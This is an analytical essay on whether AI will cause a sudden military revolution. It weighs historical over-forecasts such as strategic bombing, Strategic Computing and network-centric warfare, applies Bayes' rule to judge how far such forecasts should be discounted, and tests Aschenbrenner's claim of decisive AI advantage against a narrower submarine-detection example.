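Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology, than like the single-purpose technologies people compare it with, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly, after a long delay, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. Pruet and colleagues mention one cause of the delay. Factory owners at first used electricity only to replace a central engine, and gained much less than they did later from redesigning their factories around it.

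On this view, the country with the strongest industry and the most people who can use AI benefits most, and a lead of a few months matters little. Mitre similarly told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than being first to invent it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told OpenAI's researchers that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process". Dumbacher (2025) adds in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AI is information technology, so it has no military effect until somebody connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a pipeline.

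Those who expect a sudden change reply that AI spreads faster than electricity did, because nobody has to lay cables to each user. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by early 2026 about one person in ten was using large AI models, and American forces were already using AI to select targets in Iran. They also argue that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself, by redesigning factories, writing software and training users.

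The first reply is only partly convincing, because opening a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding an air force. The second is stronger, but it overlooks a problem Fearon describes. Turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working unit takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and keep information to themselves. AI can advise them, but a government still has to get them to agree unless it hands the decisions over to machines.

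Weisiger's account of Ukraine gives another reason to doubt that any advantage would be sudden and lasting. Each side countered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting, and any system that works well becomes the enemy's main target. An AI-equipped army would need a constant supply of replacements, so its factories would limit it as much as the quality of its AI. Weisiger still expects such an army to crush an unprepared one, as American forces did in Iraq in 2003.

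### Who benefits from the argument, and what if leaders believe it?

Lindsay thinks much of the talk about AGI is sales talk. AI companies need investors, defence contractors need orders, and both gain when officials fear that China will reach AGI first. OpenAI's paper clearly calls for caution because its authors work for a company that sells the technology they describe as transforming world politics. But they also say they can't predict how it will turn out, and people with a financial stake are sometimes right. The undersea example should be judged by whether sea trials can go ten times faster, regardless of who proposed it.

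The belief can be dangerous even if it is false because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon, leaders act on what they think AI can do. Suppose a state that is behind in AI expects to lose 100, in arbitrary units, if its rival gains a decisive advantage. It could cripple the rival's data centres, but would lose 30 by doing so. Attacking makes sense if the state thinks the rival has a more than 30 per cent chance of gaining that advantage. If the state thinks AI will improve gradually and expects to lose only 10 by being behind, it has no reason to attack even if it is certain to stay behind. Pruet and colleagues make the same comparison without numbers.

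According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think. Weisiger concludes that military AI will destabilise politics mainly if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how soon it will matter.

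## Do the past failures justify discounting threshold arguments about AI?

Sceptics have two good reasons to discount threshold arguments about AI. People who expect a threshold often reason as Douhet did, and what went wrong for him, DARPA and the network theorists could go wrong again. Neither reason shows how large the discount should be, which depends on a number nobody has measured well.

### Predicting a break with the past

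In *Douhet and the Singularity*, published on Airminded, the historian Brett Holman compares Douhet with believers in the singularity, a predicted time when technology, above all AI, will change so fast that human life becomes unrecognisable. Holman borrows the phrase "ahistorical historicism" from the Douhet scholar Thomas Hippler, who used it to describe Douhet's thinking. Douhet held that the aeroplane had changed everything, so past wars were no guide to future ones. But he also claimed to know where history was going, and he took most of his evidence from a war he had declared irrelevant.

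Other writers on air power did the same. In 1937 Frank Morison spent three-quarters of a book on the bombing of London and Paris in the First World War, and the rest arguing that future bombing would be far worse. He calculated that bombers flying at 250 miles an hour would reach London's suburbs 12 minutes after someone sighted them at Beachy Head, on the south coast.

Holman finds the same habit in Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the singularity. Kurzweil extends past trends in computer speed and human lifespan to predict immortality and uploaded minds, a future nothing like the past. Holman thinks such predictions are about as likely to come true as the airmen's. A more recent example is Zweibelson's *The Future of War and the Arrival of Techno-Eschatology* (2026). Zweibelson expects AI to exceed human thinking within a decade. He predicts "an immediate and total disruption to strategic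 thought" and argues that conventional military frameworks can't manage it.

It can be logical to predict a sudden change from a steady trend. If a pond cools by one degree an hour, anyone who knows the freezing point can say when it will freeze. Morison had found a similar threshold. A fighter needed roughly ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet, so defenders who first saw the bombers at the coast would have had almost no time to spare. This threshold was real, but radar moved it. A station that could detect bombers 93 miles out to sea gave defenders another 22 minutes. Beachy Head itself had a radar station within a few years.

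Sceptics can also point out how often people have made the same promise. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds 2022) opens with General William Westmoreland's 1969 prediction that automation would keep commanders "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama". DARPA promised something similar in 1983. The Army later wanted Future Combat Systems to help its soldiers "see first, understand first, act first", and in 2022 the Pentagon based its plan for linking all its forces on the words "sense", "make sense" and "act". Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, writes that the AI revolution has been about to arrive for nearly a century.

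The past failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that commanders will soon see everything. They are weaker evidence against threshold arguments about AI, since a sceptic in 1400 could have said much the same about the cannon before it transformed siege warfare.

### Five things that went wrong before

The three failures had similar causes, although Strategic Computing never met an opponent.

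| Cause | Strategic bombing | Strategic Computing | Network-centric warfare | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small, favourable sample | The Air Staff relied on a few raids on an unprepared London | Early programs solved toy problems | Skilled American troops had fought careless Iraqi ones | Partly |
| Ignored countermeasures | Douhet thought nothing could stop bombers | DARPA never tried its machines against an enemy | Opponents hid, dug in and used couriers | Partly |
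| A missing component | Conventional bombs were too weak | Nobody had a general vision system | Sensors couldn't tell an insurgent from a farmer | Unknown |
| Slow organisations | Britain didn't check its accuracy properly until 1941 | Research groups barely worked together | Officials struggled for years to define the concept | Yes |
| Forecasters who gain | The RAF wanted to stay independent | Researchers who supplied the timelines wanted funding | The Pentagon office promoting the idea paid for studies of it | Yes |

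AI developers can learn from a huge number of users, whereas the Air Staff based its casualty rate for London on 18 raids. But hardly any of what those users do resembles war, and developers often measure progress with benchmarks, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls a weak substitute for evaluating systems in use. Salisbury describes how an earlier generation of researchers made this mistake, when methods that worked for moving wooden blocks around a table failed to move cargo around a freight yard. The American use of AI to select targets in Iran also took place in favourable conditions, because Israel had broken Iran's air defences the year before.

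Countermeasures were the main reason the forecasts of the 1990s went wrong. Laird (2026), in *From Revolution to Reality*, argues that the technology of that period worked and that the theorists underestimated how opponents would adapt. AI gives opponents new ways to adapt. Reynolds notes that people can fool image-recognition software by altering a few pixels, and armies have always tried to mislead each other. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. He also thinks that AI would make a well-supplied defensive position even harder to attack. Today's proponents handle this problem better than Douhet did, because several of them discuss how rivals would respond.

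It is hard to tell whether AI still lacks an essential component, because people usually recognise a missing component only in hindsight. DARPA, for example, recognised one only after faster computers had failed to produce general computer vision.

Forecasters who gain from their own predictions are easy to find in every case. In his Brookings essay, O'Hanlon observed that most believers in the revolution of the 1990s saw it as something people would deliberately build, which made their prediction also an argument for a policy and a budget. AI companies are in much the same position when they tell governments how powerful their products will become.

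### Revolutions that failed in one army

Hundley's 1999 RAND study is the best on slow organisations. He thought there were "probably as many" failed military revolutions as successful ones, and he sorted the failures by what stopped them. Two of his seven obstacles concern hardware. Engineers either can't make a practical device, as with the nuclear-powered aircraft, or can't turn a working device into a usable weapon, as with the electromagnetic gun.

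The other five concern people. An army may not know how to use a weapon, or may know only in part. Its officers may dislike the new way of fighting, or it may require too much reorganisation or not suit the country's strategy.

The machine gun faced two of these obstacles. In 1870 the French mounted machine guns on artillery carriages and placed them beside their field guns at the battles of Wissembourg and Spichern. Prussian artillery had a longer range and destroyed them before they could fire. The British learned in Africa to use machine guns to support infantry. At Omdurman, in Sudan, in 1898 they killed 11,000 of their opponents, mostly with six machine guns, and lost 48 soldiers. But British officers considered the machine gun a weapon for colonial wars, unsuitable against other Europeans.

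The British army also tested tanks early. In manoeuvres on Salisbury Plain in 1926, an armoured force advanced 25 miles and wrecked the defenders' position. German observers learned from the exercise, but the British generals rejected the all-tank units that reformers wanted because creating them would have disrupted too much of the existing army.

In Hundley's examples of hardware failure, nobody had succeeded by the time he wrote, but when an organisation failed, another army usually carried out the revolution instead. Slow organisations are therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular country will use military AI well or on time, but a poor reason to doubt that any country will.

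Successful forecasts have some of the same weaknesses. When Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in 1940, nobody had set off an atomic explosion or separated more than a trace of the uranium-235 they needed. Organisations were also slow to act. In 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had not responded to Britain's reports on the bomb, and found that the official in charge had locked them in his safe. A sceptic using the table above could have found three of its five warning signs and dismissed the atomic bomb. But Frisch and Peierls had little to gain from exaggerating, and they considered how an opponent might respond. This is only one case, but it suggests that self-interest and neglect of the opponent may be better warning signs than thin evidence.

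### Why AI might be different

Believers in a threshold have four main replies. The first is that AI may supply what the earlier systems lacked. Salisbury writes that Strategic Computing's machines stored and retrieved data well but were far worse than people at learning, judgement and recognising patterns. Neural networks have since made computers very good at learning and recognising patterns in many kinds of data. If those abilities were what was missing, we can learn little from the failures of the 1980s about machines that have them.

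This reply works well for the robot scout but less well for network-centric warfare, where often nobody had collected the information that forces needed. Better pattern recognition would not have helped American officers learn why an Iraqi villager refused to report a bomb. Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because companies operate in stable institutions, which war may not provide. A delivery company can learn from millions of similar trips, but an enemy who works out what the software detects will change tactics.

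Another reply is that many of Strategic Computing's technical goals were reasonable but were met later than planned. Someone who wrote off long-distance robot driving when the programme ended in 1993 would have been right for twelve years and then wrong. This is a strong argument for discounting dates more heavily than outcomes. A government choosing equipment for the next five years can reasonably be sceptical about a threshold that may be reached late, but one designing a submarine to serve for forty years has much less reason to ignore it.

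The atomic bomb is the believers' best example of a real threshold. According to Grace (2015), the power of explosives per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times, a factor of more than 2,000, with the first nuclear weapons.

Even this jump did not show up on some measures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is rough and favours TNT, since it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, someone tracking only explosive power per dollar would have seen no improvement in 1945, and a sceptic who relies on one trend in AI could miss a change in the same way.

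But one example proves little about how common thresholds are. Scott Alexander makes this point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in attacking the argument that AI must be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee. He admits that his own side argues in a similar way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI, likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but most sceptics about military AI only call a threshold unlikely.

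The most important reply is that AI may be more general than the bombers Douhet wrote about or the networks Cebrowski wrote about. Some people expect it to provide a general ability to invent weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports a common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Someone who believes a threshold argument about AI can use this objection to support it, because an AI that could invent many kinds of weapons wouldn't depend on any particular one working.

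Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI could produce 50 new kinds of weapon and that each has a 2 per cent chance of being decisive. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one is decisive is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

No forecaster of bombers could have made this argument, which builds a large probability from many small ones. But the chances are probably not independent, because one response may work against many weapons. A country that can still deliver a few nuclear warheads can deter an enemy armed with any of the 50. If there is a 70 per cent chance that this response works against all of them, the combined probability falls from 64 per cent to $0.3 \times 64 \approx 19$ per cent.

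AI's generality also makes the claim harder to refute, because when one proposed weapon fails, a believer can say that AI will invent another. Weisiger accepts that "almost by definition" nobody can predict what such a wonder weapon would look like, which may be true but leaves a government with no specific prediction to check.

### How much is a forecast worth?

A forecast of a military revolution is useful evidence only if people make such forecasts more often when a revolution is coming than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters:

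$$P = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a revolution before a forecast, and $P$ is the probability after it. $h$ is the share of revolutions that somebody forecasts, and $f$ is the share of technologies that don't cause a revolution but get a forecast.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that 100 of 1,000 technologies will cause a revolution, so $p$ is 10 per cent. Forecasters predict 80 of those 100. If they also predict a revolution for 40 per cent of the other 900, they make 360 false forecasts, and 80 of their 440 forecasts, or about 18 per cent, come true. If they predict a revolution for only 10 per cent of the 900, they make 90 false forecasts, and 80 of their 170 forecasts, or about 47 per cent, come true.

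| False revolutions that get a forecast | Probability after a forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% |

Strategic bombing of cities, Strategic Computing and lockout by networks are three false forecasts, but $f$ also depends on how many technologies did not cause a revolution. If there were 30, $f$ would be 10 per cent, and if there were only seven or eight, it would be about 40 per cent. A sceptic who names more failures still can't estimate $f$ without also counting the technologies that nobody hyped and that had little effect.

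O'Hanlon's list of 29 technologies is one of the few that includes such cases. On his looser standard, fast progress, he correctly predicted three of the five technologies that advanced quickly and wrongly predicted fast progress for seven of the 24 that didn't. A forecast with that record would raise a 10 per cent starting probability to about 19 per cent. On his stricter standard, revolutionary progress, he correctly predicted two of three and made no false forecasts among the other 26. His true rate of false forecasts could still be as high as 11 per cent, but even at that rate a forecast would raise the probability to about 40 per cent. His record therefore supports either a large discount or a much smaller one, depending on the standard. He was also a careful analyst, and his errors may not resemble those of an enthusiast.

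If failures are about as common as successes, as was Hundley's impression, the figure would be 50 per cent. To reach that from a starting point of 10 per cent, real revolutions would have to attract forecasts nine times as often as false ones. Hundley listed examples of both but did not count them. He said he knew of only two twentieth-century revolutions without readily observable public signs beforehand, the atomic bomb and perhaps stealth aircraft. This suggests that $h$ is high, but it is no evidence about $f$.

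Nobody has a better number, for good reasons. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found that he could learn little from old ones. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with. Most forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Alexander says that a sceptic who uses past false alarms as a reason for doubt should show that they are more common than warnings people wrongly ignored. He thinks showing this is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

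Bayes' rule also limits the discount. If an AI company would predict a revolution whether or not one was coming, then $h$ and $f$ are equal, the forecast carries no information, and the probability stays at 10 per cent rather than falling. Exposing a forecaster's motives is therefore a reason to ignore the forecast and judge the claim on other evidence.

The other evidence, which affects $p$, matters as much as the forecasters' record. If a technology has a 30 per cent chance of causing a revolution before we consider any forecasts, a forecast of revolution raises that to 46 per cent, even with the pessimistic false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. People who disagree about AI often disagree about this starting point, which will be low for someone who sees AI as another military computer program and much higher for someone who sees it as an automated scientist.

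### What a threshold claim must state

A forecaster can escape much of the discount by making a claim that others can judge directly. Such a claim needs five parts:

- **Mechanism.** It explains what changes at the threshold and why. Frisch and Peierls could say why neutrons multiply in a large lump of uranium and escape from a small one.
- **Level.** It says how capable the technology must be, in units that somebody can measure.
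- **The opponent's best reply.** It names the strongest response a competent enemy could make and explains why that response would fail or come too late.
- **Date.** It says when this will happen, so that people can tell whether it is late.
- **Test.** It names a result, short of a war, that would show the claim to be wrong.

The threshold is especially hard to state for AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that it is hard to reason about an intelligence that, by definition, has no limits. It argues that an advanced AI would more likely get around a supposed limit than break it. For example, it might be unable to crack a perfect code but could trick somebody into revealing the message. Anyone making a claim that depends on such tricks should still state how good the AI has to be.

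Cautious wording can also make a forecast uninformative. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Jim Mitre of RAND telling senators that AGI "might enable" an advantage through "a decisive wonder weapon". This is sensible as a warning to plan for several possibilities, but no outcome could prove it wrong as a forecast.

The 1940 memorandum had every part except a date. It said only that separating enough uranium might take several months in the best case. Its estimate of the critical mass was far too low, but it also proposed separating some uranium-235 and measuring it, which would reveal the error. DARPA's plan had dates and tests, so observers could see within about four years that the land vehicle was in trouble. Douhet gave a level, but only another war could test it. A claim that meets the five conditions can still be false, but people can find that out more easily.

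### One AI claim tested

Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of months in AI could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. This claim is worth testing because many other arguments depend on it. The table uses invented figures to compare it with a narrower claim about finding submarines.

| | Aschenbrenner's claim | A narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | AI speeds up AI research, then weapons research | AI finds a better superconductor, and navies use it in magnetic detectors |
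| Level | From "roughly human-level" to "substantially superhuman" | Each detector finds a quiet submarine 20 kilometres away |
| Best reply | Would have to cover every way of delivering a warhead | Mobile launchers, decoys and patrols close to home |
| Date | Around 2030, judging by his dates for superintelligence | End of 2035 |
| Test | None short of a crisis or war | A navy tries to track ten of its own submarines for a month |

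Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest on how AI would produce a military advantage and weakest on how to tell whether a system has reached the threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states that his conclusion requires superintelligence to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. A government could know that a system was "substantially superhuman" without knowing whether it could do that. An AI could be far better than any person at designing sensors and still leave the enemy with enough warheads to destroy several cities.

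The submarine claim is easier to examine because some of the numbers follow from physics. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, and existing airborne detectors work at a range of roughly one kilometre. Reaching 20 kilometres would take a signal-to-noise improvement of about $20^3 = 8{,}000$ times. A better superconductor might make the detector more sensitive, but the detector would then also pick up more of the natural magnetic noise from waves and the earth's field. AI would have to help separate the submarine's signal from that noise as well as find the material.

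A detector with a range of 20 kilometres covers about 1,260 square kilometres. The North Atlantic covers roughly 40 million, so a navy would need at least

$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000}{1{,}260} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ detectors}$$

With a range of five kilometres, it would need more than 500,000. A small improvement in range could therefore turn an absurd plan into one that a rich country might attempt, which is how a real threshold could arise.

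History offers some support for the mechanism. Grace found that a new class of superconductors, discovered in 1986, raised the highest working temperature in one jump by about as much as 150 years of progress at the earlier rate. But forty years later navies still couldn't reliably track quiet submarines across an ocean, so a breakthrough in the material is clearly not enough to give them that ability.

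The opponent's reply is a bigger problem for a lead of "mere months". A navy would probably need years to build 32,000 detectors and put them in the sea, and its rival would use that time to catch up or to hide more warheads on land. Hatz describes research by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the wartime bomb programme. He concludes that equally strict security around AI would still leave rival teams close behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives the believers' answer that a lead might grow once AI does the research. Even then, the detectors would still arrive years later unless the leader's AI also sped up the factories and ships.

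The narrower claim fails if, by the end of 2035, no navy can track all ten of its own submarines for a month. If a navy succeeds, the next test is whether its rival's mobile launchers and decoys still work.
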